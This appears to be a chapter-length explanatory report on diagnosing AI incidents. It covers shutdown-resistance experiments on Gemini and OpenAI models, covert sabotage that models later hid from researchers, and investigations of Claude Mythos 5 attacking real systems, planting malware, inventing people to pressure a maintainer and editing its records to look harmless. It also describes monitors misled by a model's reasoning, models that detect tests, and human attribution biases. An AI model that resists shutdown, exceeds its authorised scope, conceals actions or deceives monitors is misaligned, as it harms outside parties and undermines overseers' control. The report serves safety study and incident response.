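The best-known test of clearer instructions followed Palisade Research's report that some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a close variant of Palisade's setup and ran it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each version of the instructions.

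The model had to fetch problems one at a time with a command and submit its answers at the end. On the third request, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. Making that request meant losing the chance to submit anything. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made the next request immediately, a stricter standard than Palisade's, which counted successful sabotage. Gemini complied 7% of the time. In the other runs, it mostly tried to submit early, save its work, or read the files that controlled the shutdown.

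Next, the researchers told the model beforehand that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply. Compliance rose to 84%. In some of the remaining runs, the model tried to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run, which looks like deliberate resistance. But whenever it failed to comply, the model wrote in its chain of thought, the text it produced before acting, about finishing the problems or at least saving its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

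Finally, they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and that it should keep requesting problems. Compliance reached 100% and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have triggered any survival drive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with each of these two versions. The researchers also restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

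Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that such confusion over priorities is better evidence of accident risk than of misalignment. They don't rule out that the model mildly prefers to stay on. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The two researchers also expect that resistance to shutdown could return in a modified setup.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer prompts reduced resistance in Palisade's own tests but didn't always end it. One prompt said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own setup, those prompts worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports large differences between models in more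 than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it came from the system prompt, the text with which a developer sets up a model, than when it came from the user. That pattern would be odd for a survival drive, but it also weakens the hope that a clear instruction will settle the matter.

A commenter on the study raised a deeper objection. Suppose a model works out that staying on would help it finish its task, but gives more weight to explicit orders. A clear order about shutdown would then fix the shutdown problem, but the same reasoning could still lead to other unwanted shortcuts that no order had mentioned. One of the researchers replied that a model that picks up its goal from the prompt, and drops it when the prompt changes, is much less worrying than one that carries a goal from one situation to the next. The two agreed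 that the experiment is poor evidence for a general drive to survive, but they disagreed, mainly about how reassuring it is that an instruction works.

The objection means that a quick improvement can mislead responders. If they tell a dispatcher that protects its eight-minute figure to send crews to the distant district, it might obey and then make up the lost minutes by neglecting other callers who are slow to reach, perhaps people in tall buildings. Responders who give a direct order should watch the calls that the order doesn't cover.

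Failure to improve can also mislead, because a system may lack the skill to use new facts, or may hold a false belief so firmly that plain instructions don't change it. For example, telling Sonnet to continue its mission did not correct its belief that there was no business left to run.

### Concealment

Hiding an action suggests that the system can tell people would not accept it. A system that has lost skill or made an honest mistake has no reason to hide what it did. Concealment is therefore the strongest of the five signs for the narrower kind of misalignment, in which a system knows it is going against its users.

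Lynch and colleagues ran their laboratory scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and kept the interference secret in 11 of them. In the run described above, it considered mentioning the change, left it out, and reported a routine success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly about unapproved changes. The other 11 models interfered covertly in a single run between them.

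These numbers come from one scenario, which the researchers had refined while searching for bad behavior. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini remarked that it might be in a test, and a model that thinks its situation is fictional may play the villain. Secret interference was only slightly more common in those runs (7 of 12) than in the others (4 of 8), but the samples are too small to rule out role-play as an explanation.

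A record can be incomplete because of error rather than concealment. A system may lose track of what it did, or report a plan as if it had carried it out. In a flood, a failed network link could delete half of the hypothetical dispatcher's log. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public sources, instructs its automated classifier to assume an ordinary error whenever it is uncertain. That is sensible for counting incidents, although the paper predicts that the assumption will become less plausible for some kinds of behavior as models grow more capable. Selective gaps are better evidence of concealment than gaps in general. If the dispatcher's log were complete for nearby calls and blank for distant ones, a broken link would be a poor explanation. Investigators' tests of apparent deception in Anthropic's Claude models apply to calmer conditions.

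A system that acts openly may still be pursuing an unintended goal. Most of the models in the laboratory scenario sometimes overrode the team and said so, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs. A system that learned a proxy goal in training may also act openly because it can't tell that anyone would object. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin in full view.

### The signs in the invented flood

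The most useful signs to combine are skill at individual tasks, which is evidence against lost skill, and the response to a corrected map, which can count against a mistaken belief. If the dispatcher routes nearby crews well but still leaves distant callers waiting after it has been shown to be using a correct map, the main remaining explanations are a misunderstood order and the eight-minute figure. Errors that change sharply at the eight-minute limit would point to the figure. Persistence adds less evidence. Concealment would add a lot, but responders shouldn't expect to see it.

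| Sign | Lost skill | Outdated map | Protecting the eight-minute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in the parts | Poor routes for nearby crews too | Good routes where the map is right | Good routes for the trips it makes |
| Errors favoring one quantity | Errors help and hurt the figure | Errors follow roads wrongly marked closed | Errors follow the eight-minute limit, even on open roads |
| New route when blocked | Stalls or repeats itself | May keep recalling crews until the map changes | Finds other ways to keep crews close by |
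| Response to facts or clearer orders | Little change | Sends crews once it uses the right map | Little change from the map; may obey an order and neglect other slow calls |
| Concealment | Garbled or patchy records | Openly lists the district as unreachable | Often none; selective gaps if it has learned that people object |

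## How investigators establish the cause afterwards

After an emergency, investigators can put the system back into the same situation and change one thing at a time, which responders can rarely do. Model forensics, as researchers practiced it in 2026, is built around this. Investigators read the model's chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then test them with counterfactual re-runs, in which they restart the model from a recorded point with one thing changed and see whether its action changes. They accept an explanation only if methods with different weaknesses support it. In September 2026, this kind of work led Anthropic to reverse its own account of several break-ins by its Claude models.

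### From reading to testing

A chain of thought is useful for finding hypotheses but much less useful for choosing between them. When Aditya and Gerson investigated why Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle on a company that sold surveillance technology, they began by reading what the model wrote in several runs. This gave them five possible motives: a legal duty to disclose, protecting investors, protecting the company, moral objections, and a belief that it was being told through the files to speak up. They also noted that the prompt described a workflow whose logs people seldom checked, which might lead a model with one of these motives to act on it instead of leaving the matter to a person.

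In its explanations, the model endorsed many of these motives at once. Removing the ethically troubling content changed its behavior by far the most, but ethical concern was not the motive it cited most often.

Before testing any motive, the researchers replaced the troubling file with a mundane one. Whistleblowing fell from 65% of runs to none, so the file had caused it, not some quirk of the set-up. They then removed the possible motives one at a time and in combination. Legal concerns and the risk to investors each had a moderate effect of about 10 percentage points, and the risk to the company had almost none. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together. Changing the country in the files from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but did once they had removed several other motives, so testing each factor alone would have missed the country's effect.

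Investigators can't check a model's true motive directly, so they have to rely on agreement between methods. That agreement is weak evidence if the methods can fail for the same reason. Reading the model's chain of thought and asking it why it acted both rely on its account of itself, so a misleading account can mislead investigators in both cases. Re-running the incident with edits doesn't rely on that account, but an edit may change more than the investigators intended.

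### A model that skipped a tedious repair

*Model Incrimination* attributed Kimi K2 Thinking's bypassing of an error check, which occurred in 13% of runs, to effort avoidance. The model bypassed the check less often when there was less to repair, but an honest misunderstanding could produce the same pattern. A model that thought large repairs were outside its assignment might fix a handful of errors and leave hundreds. The researchers therefore looked at the advice the model gave to others, where the two explanations made different predictions. It never advised leaving the errors alone, which fits effort avoidance better than a misunderstanding.

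Behavior that appears in only 13% of runs takes many re-runs to test. Even if an edit has no effect, five re-runs will show no bypass about half the time, and 20 will show none about 6% of the time. The hypothetical flood dispatcher, which left 18 of 20 distant calls waiting, would be much easier to test because it fails so often.

Kimi K2 Thinking made no attempt to cover up the bypass, but this is weak evidence that it didn't knowingly defy the user. A model that has made an honest mistake will leave its work in plain sight, and so will many models that know they are cutting a corner. A model hides something only if it expects someone to look and object, and is willing to deceive them. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest model never covers up and a knowing one leaves the evidence in place eight times in ten. The absence of a cover-up then favors honesty by only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 to 1,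 while a cover-up would have been much stronger evidence that the model knew.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis and its second

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Each test gave a model a fictional target and asked it to retrieve hidden data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it took them for part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise described Claude Mythos 5 as believing it was in a simulation. On this account, the model had a mistaken belief, like the invented dispatcher with its outdated map.

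The company withdrew that account on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, in which they kept trying to complete their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

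Mythos 5 was involved in the incident that worried the company most. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model planted malware in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a company's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly called all of this a simulation.

Anthropic checked whether the model could recognize the evidence it had received. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output the model had received, one at a time and without the surrounding history, and asked whether the output pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to point to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other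 27%.

The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question that nobody had asked the original, which was busy with a task. The original had also read that it had no internet access, which gave it a fair reason to expect a simulation at the start. But that reason should have weakened as contrary evidence piled up, and the result still makes lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

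Instead, the model became more certain. Investigators paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it said they might in as many as 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, that figure was close to zero. Its answers also changed for reasons that had little to do with evidence. Twice during the run, software condensed the model's history into a summary, as is usual in long tasks. Acknowledgment fell to nearly zero after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second.

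Other answers were inconsistent too. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when investigators described their question as a private note, and 13% otherwise. When it conceded some chance of real harm and investigators asked why it was carrying on, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

### What changed the model's actions

These answers cast doubt on the model's stated belief, but they are still the model's own statements. The re-runs are more informative because they measure what it did.

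If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about whether the systems were real, signs that they were should have made it stop. Investigators added such signs just before the point where it committed to its plan. The share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. In one re-run, it said it was looking at either the real service or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

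Investigators also tried a more explicit edit, adding one line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. In those re-runs the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

They also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read before acting, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. Aditya and Gerson similarly traced a case of deception in another model, DeepSeek R1, to its tendency to stay consistent with earlier behavior that they had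 written into its history themselves.

Mythos 5 seems to have needed near-certainty before it would stop, and it read the evidence in a way that kept it from becoming certain. In the terms of the earlier dispatcher example, this is a self-serving reading of evidence combined with recklessness. The two simplest explanations do not fit, because a model with an ordinary false belief should have responded to the added signs, and one indifferent to real harm should have ignored the blunt statement too. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

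The evidence from inside the model is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats the result as a hint. The investigators found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

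The results also weaken one of the tests in the Kimi case, where researchers inferred what the model believed partly from the advice it gave to others. Copies of Mythos 5 questioned outside the task correctly read evidence that the model had misread during the task. A model's answers to detached questions may therefore show what it can conclude rather than what it believed when it acted.

### Similar break-ins with different causes

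In July, the same explanation seemed to cover all the incidents. Re-runs separated them.

An internal research model lost access to its assigned target when the test environment shut the target down on schedule. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a sealed replica, and attacked neighboring systems. It eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When investigators re-ran the model from the same point, for up to ten actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs, so reading the original transcript alone might have given false reassurance.

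That small rate of stopping depended on what the model believed. It never stopped when the investigators substituted a fictitious company name, and it always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. When they told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. The model's drive to finish the task had mattered partly because it had no way to quit.

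Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's website, not a simulated one, but the company had almost the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed that it had permission. Adding the website's domain registration record, which showed a business several years old, only reduced the share of re-runs in which the model kept interacting with the site from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was only reading. A firm note in the instructions reduced it to zero.

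The right fix depends on these differences. A clear statement of who had authorized what might have prevented Opus 4.7's attack, but better evidence about what was real would not have. Even a clear rule lost its effect on Mythos 5 unless someone repeated it.

The cause of a behavior can also mean its origin in training, and Anthropic found only clues about that. One clue is that many training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or risky acts on the grounds that a website or application wasn't real, and it was right that it wasn't real. A model trained this way may conclude that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, a habit that becomes dangerous when the model moves from training to the open internet.

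Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where only accepting failure earned a reward. Staff found the other version more usable, and the company released it, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, investigators took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both had started from the same checkpoint, which scored about 5.2. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but it doesn't establish why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models that also lacked them.

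### How far to trust chains of thought and logs

Anthropic's investigators say they trust chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is odd, since relying on the chain of thought led to the wrong diagnosis in July. Experience helps researchers interpret a model's self-reports, but it doesn't make those reports more accurate.

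In the company's own test, an automated monitor that read the full record of the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was involved. When investigators removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. However, the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. It therefore makes sense to have one reader examine the actions without the explanations and another examine both, then look at where they disagree.

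Anthropic acknowledges several other limits. Small changes in wording altered the models' answers. The edited transcripts and simulated replies could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions. Most re-runs also began partway through an incident, so a model may have misbehaved partly because its history already contained misbehavior. Other language models graded most of the results, and staff could not check every grade. The company is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

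Most of the evidence comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it. It also signed an agreement giving METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, access to further transcripts and to employees for an independent investigation. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended.

Logs are more reliable than self-reports, but they can be incomplete. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of records that included a fourth incident. In that incident, which happened in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after repeatedly trying to abandon an impossible task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A model with access to the outside world can also change the traces it leaves there, so investigators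 need a copy of the record that the model cannot edit.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar behavior in its own tests in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

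Here the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so the model had not been misled about its connection. In some runs, though, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within the permitted limits. This can't be the whole cause, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

When someone challenged its code in public, the model also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Such concealment, which was absent in the Kimi case, can indicate a knowing violation. But a model that takes the maintainer for a character in an exercise might deceive that character as part of the exercise. Hiding the same activity from the institute's staff would have been much stronger evidence that the model knew its operators would object. At first the institute said it could not be certain what the model had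 believed.

The fuller investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 23 October. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model reads during a long task and added to it up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

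Anthropic's blunt statement had stopped the original attack completely, and placement probably explains part of the difference between the two results. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model had read, while the institute put its warning in a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would usually come in the developer's or user's instructions. The fading reminders in Anthropic's re-runs also suggest that a warning's position matters a great deal.

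The researchers next examined the model's arguments and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, such as concluding that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools. A person who uses such tools would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue.

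That one-sidedness is suggestive, but the maintainer was real, so a model arguing for the truth had plenty of good evidence and little need for bad arguments. A fairer comparison would include cases where the maintainer was simulated, to see whether the model then made equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day, reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, matching the institute's count. Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) that the company regarded the conduct as severe. The institute and the company shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if they had worked in isolation.

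### Why newer models behaved better

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because those models more often detect that their conduct is being tested.

The institute's evidence comes from 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

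In September, Anthropic had suggested that better training was responsible, and its comparison of two versions from the same checkpoint supports this. The comparison doesn't fully answer the institute, because the extra exercises might also have taught the model to recognize tests. In Anthropic's simulated replication, the improvement was smaller. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of harmful acts than just delivering harmful code, and its automated tester tried to provoke them, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

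Such tests can mislead when the model suspects that the situation isn't real. It may behave unusually well if it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse than it otherwise would if it only thinks the people it meets are simulated. In the institute's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the institute left that model out of its reconstruction of the July incident. Counterfactual re-runs will become harder to interpret as more models recognize the reconstruction.

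Testing before release had also given little warning. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behavior roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. But in the later replication, Opus 4.8 took severely harmful action in 39% of runs, less than half as often as Mythos 5. The earlier tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

### What could be ready within hours

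These investigations were slow. Anthropic needed about six weeks to revise its July diagnosis, and the institute published its findings about twelve weeks after it discovered the incident and stopped the tests. Much of that time was spent building things that an operator could build before an emergency.

Investigators first need complete records, because nobody can recreate them later. For the invented dispatcher, an operator would need to save each call, the positions of the ambulances, the map in use, the instructions, the software version, any setting that controls randomness, and the dispatcher's earlier decisions. The fading reminders suggest that a model's recent actions can influence its next one, so a re-run from a blank history may not reproduce the failure. The operator would also need a copy of the dispatcher that cannot send real ambulances, and a simulator to supply realistic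 replies from crews and callers.

With these in place, investigators could check within minutes whether the saved map wrongly showed the district as cut off. They could then load a verified map and re-run one of the 18 neglected calls twice, first with a trip longer than eight minutes, as in the flood, and then with the nearest simulated ambulance moved so that the trip takes seven minutes. If the old map was the only fault, the dispatcher should send a crew both times. If the dispatcher is protecting its eight-minute figure, it should send a crew only on the shorter trip. If it has misread an order to avoid floodwater as covering the whole district, it should not send a crew either time, and a clearer order should change that.

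Staff could write these edits in advance and try them on ordinary days to check for side effects. They could also agree beforehand on how many re-runs to make and what result would count against each explanation, which makes it harder to settle on a convenient answer under pressure. If each re-run takes a minute, twenty re-runs of each of the two conditions would take 40 minutes on a single copy of the dispatcher, and less on several.

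Such a quick test could identify what changes the dispatcher's decisions, which may be enough to choose a temporary repair. It couldn't show how training produced the fault, or whether the dispatcher would behave differently if it recognized that the situation was a reconstruction. Answering those questions requires specialists, access to the training records, and probably weeks of work.

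## Why responders misread the failure

Responders have to judge what is wrong with a misbehaving AI system within minutes or hours, long before any investigation can establish the cause. They may mistake a malfunction for intentional behavior, or dismiss the pursuit of an unintended goal as a malfunction. Psychologists have studied the first error for decades, mostly with gadgets, robots and simple games. There is less evidence on the second, and it comes mainly from how people have handled AI incidents.

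### Seeing intention in a malfunction

People more readily credit a machine with a mind when it surprises them. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Making sense by making sentient*. In one study, participants who reported more frequent computer malfunctions also attributed more mental states to their computers. This is a correlation, and someone who already thinks of a computer as moody may remember more of its faults. In three further studies, participants attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. The unpredictable machines also produced more activity in brain regions that people use to think about other minds.

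In another study in the series, researchers showed participants videos of a robot and paid some of them, chosen at random, to predict its behavior. The paid participants rated the robot as more humanlike than the others did. Responders in a flood have a much stronger reason than a small payment to predict what a system will do next.

*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) traces these results to a need to understand and control one's surroundings. In a related study, participants described some things, such as a robot or a puppy, in human terms and others objectively. They felt they could understand and predict the things they had described in human terms better, but Waytz notes that nobody has shown that they could. A responder who decides that a dispatcher "wants" to abandon a district may likewise feel better informed without being so.

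These studies don't show that people literally believe a faulty gadget has plans. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, gives the example of a driver who thinks nothing of a car that starts but gets angry at one that won't. Epley takes the brain scans as a sign that attributing intentions to the car may be more than a figure of speech. However, the same driver would probably still call a mechanic to repair it.

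Harm also makes people look for an agent, even when the harm isn't surprising. The first experiments in Carey Morewedge's *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants judged whether their partner was a person or a computer. They more often believed it was a person when the offer was unusually bad for them than when it was unusually good. They did so even when the human partners had no money at stake and so gained nothing from a mean offer.

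In two later experiments, participants gambled while an impartial person might have been influencing the results. They suspected that person's influence more after losses than after wins, although they knew both were equally likely. Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen* also reports that the difference appeared whether participants expected to win or to lose. The tendency seems to start early. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, found that six-month-old babies treated a mechanical claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome, but not when it caused a good one.

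Morewedge's participants chose between an agent and chance, or between a person and a computer, with the computer as the explanation that involved no intentions. Responders already know that an AI system made the decisions, and have to work out what those decisions were meant to achieve. The experiments therefore support the idea that people lean toward intentional explanations after harm, but they don't measure how strong that tendency would be in a flood.

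Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, blame averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. In a second experiment, which varied the story, blame averaged 47 for the AI and 87 for the user when the user had ordered the hacking. Blame for the AI averaged 74 when it chose a criminal way to do what the user asked, and 73 when it decided by itself to seek power and hacked the accounts to get it.

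Those last two cases call for very different diagnoses. A system that seeks power for itself may go on to do much worse things than one that took a bad shortcut, and it needs a different repair. But participants blamed the two about equally, apparently because the AI chose the harmful method in both. Responders' anger at a system is therefore a poor guide to what it was aiming at.

People don't always judge machines more harshly than humans. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants saw the human as the main cause even when the human did exactly what the AI had done. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and finds mixed results. In one study of automated driving, people blamed the machine less than the human, and in another they blamed it more.

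Stress probably makes responders even more inclined to see a failure as intentional. Waytz describes experiments in which adults under heavy mental load more often endorsed purposes as explanations for natural events, and others in which people who had lost a sense of control saw more patterns in fuzzy images. In another experiment, some participants controlled an electromagnet that moved a set of marbles, while others only watched. Those who controlled the magnet rarely attributed intentions to the marbles, and those who watched did so more often. Responders who can't control a system are more like the participants who only watched.

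Attributing goals to a machine also leads people to assume that it is rational and consistent, according to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*. In the invented flood, a responder who suspects the dispatcher of protecting its eight-minute figure may count the next delay as further evidence, even if a flat tire caused it. Some responders may be more inclined than others to see a goal in the first place. *Intentional or Designed* cites research in which a person's brain activity at rest predicted whether they would explain a robot's behavior by its intentions or by its design.

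### Taking a goal for a malfunction

Responders who make the opposite error, mistaking a learned goal for incompetence, usually start from a sensible judgment, because maps go out of date and networks drop messages far more often than anyone discovers a learned goal. People are also used to AI systems making mistakes. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbot errors, found that 40% of reactions to biased answers described them as minor errors, and about 12% of reactions to factual mistakes blamed human error, such as unclear input. These were reactions to short examples, and calling an error minor doesn't identify its cause. But bias can come from training, and people who dismiss it as minor have little reason to look for its source.

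In an emergency, responders who look for a fault will nearly always find a real one, and may stop there. *AgentRx* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing AI agents' failures from their logs, with a useful check against stopping too early. When something has blocked an agent, the reviewer asks whether its plan would have been correct without the block. In the invented flood, the outdated map explains the waiting calls only if the dispatcher would have sent crews had the map been correct. The method also has a category for inconclusive cases, which reviewers should use sparingly. That may suit reviews of finished logs, but "inconclusive" will often be the right answer halfway through a flood.

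Responders will ask the maker, who usually knows the system best. The maker may prefer to find a malfunction, because a faulty map needs a correction while a goal learned in training may be present in every copy of the product. This preference needn't be dishonest, since engineers may start with the kinds of fault they know how to fix. Outsiders may also lack the figures to check the maker's account, as happened with Waymo's explanation of its stalled cars. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even a company that cares only about speed has a selfish reason to take misalignment seriously, because a model that sabotages research would slow the company down.

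Earlier scares make people more skeptical too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, explains that many of the best-known cases of lying, sabotage and blackmail by AI came from staged tests. Researchers gave models conflicting instructions, threatened to shut them down, or offered them chances to escape oversight. People who thought these cases had happened in ordinary use, and later learned they were staged, will probably discount the next warning.

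Some skepticism that a failure reflects a bad goal is reasonable. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that a capable system with a bad goal would be most likely to act where it had an innocent explanation available. Skepticism would then best protect that system in the cases where responders most needed to catch it.

Systems that use language can also produce the innocent explanation themselves. Anthropic's first diagnosis of its models' break-ins, which the company later reversed, relied on a model's stated beliefs. A pleasant manner may add to the effect. Chicago Booth describes a driving-simulator experiment in which some participants drove themselves, some rode in a silent self-driving car, and some rode in one called Iris, which announced its actions in a soothing voice. Iris's passengers rated their car as more intelligent and trustworthy than the other two groups did,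 although a name and a voice don't make a car drive better. They were also calmer when the researchers staged an accident. People who see a mind in a machine can therefore trust it or suspect it, depending on whether it reassures or frightens them.

### Holding on to the first diagnosis

Responders may keep their first explanation too long, whichever it is. Researchers who study human error call it a fixation error when people keep believing a diagnosis after the evidence is against it. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is a well-documented example.

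At about four in the morning, pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found that a light in the control room misled the operators. The light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

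A second instrument led the operators to cut the cooling water. It measured the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the plant had no instrument to show whether water covered the reactor core, so staff assumed that it did as long as the pressurizer level was high enough. That worked in ordinary conditions, but during the accident, steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the core was losing water. The operators had learned in training not to fill the pressurizer completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

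The operators had plenty of evidence that the valve was open. The pressure was falling, and the drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, well above the 200°F that one emergency procedure gave as a sign of an open valve. But the operators knew that the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, and they expected it to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened briefly. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building. For each sign, the operators either had another explanation or didn't grasp what it meant.

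The operators also had too much to look at. More than 100 alarms went off early in the emergency, with no way to tell which ones were important, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. One operator later told investigators of wanting to throw the alarm panel away.

Someone closed a backup valve after two hours and 22 minutes. By one account, a representative of the reactor's maker asked about it on a conference call, and by another, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. An operator also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If either of the first two accounts is right, the idea came from someone who hadn't spent the night defending the first diagnosis. That would be a good reason to bring in a fresh observer, though one accident with disputed testimony isn't enough to establish that this works.

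The operators' fixation was partly a failure of reasoning, but the crew at Three Mile Island had also never learned the explanation that fitted what they saw. In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, the pressurizer level had risen, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency water. No serious harm followed, because that reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Both the reactor's maker and the regulator investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

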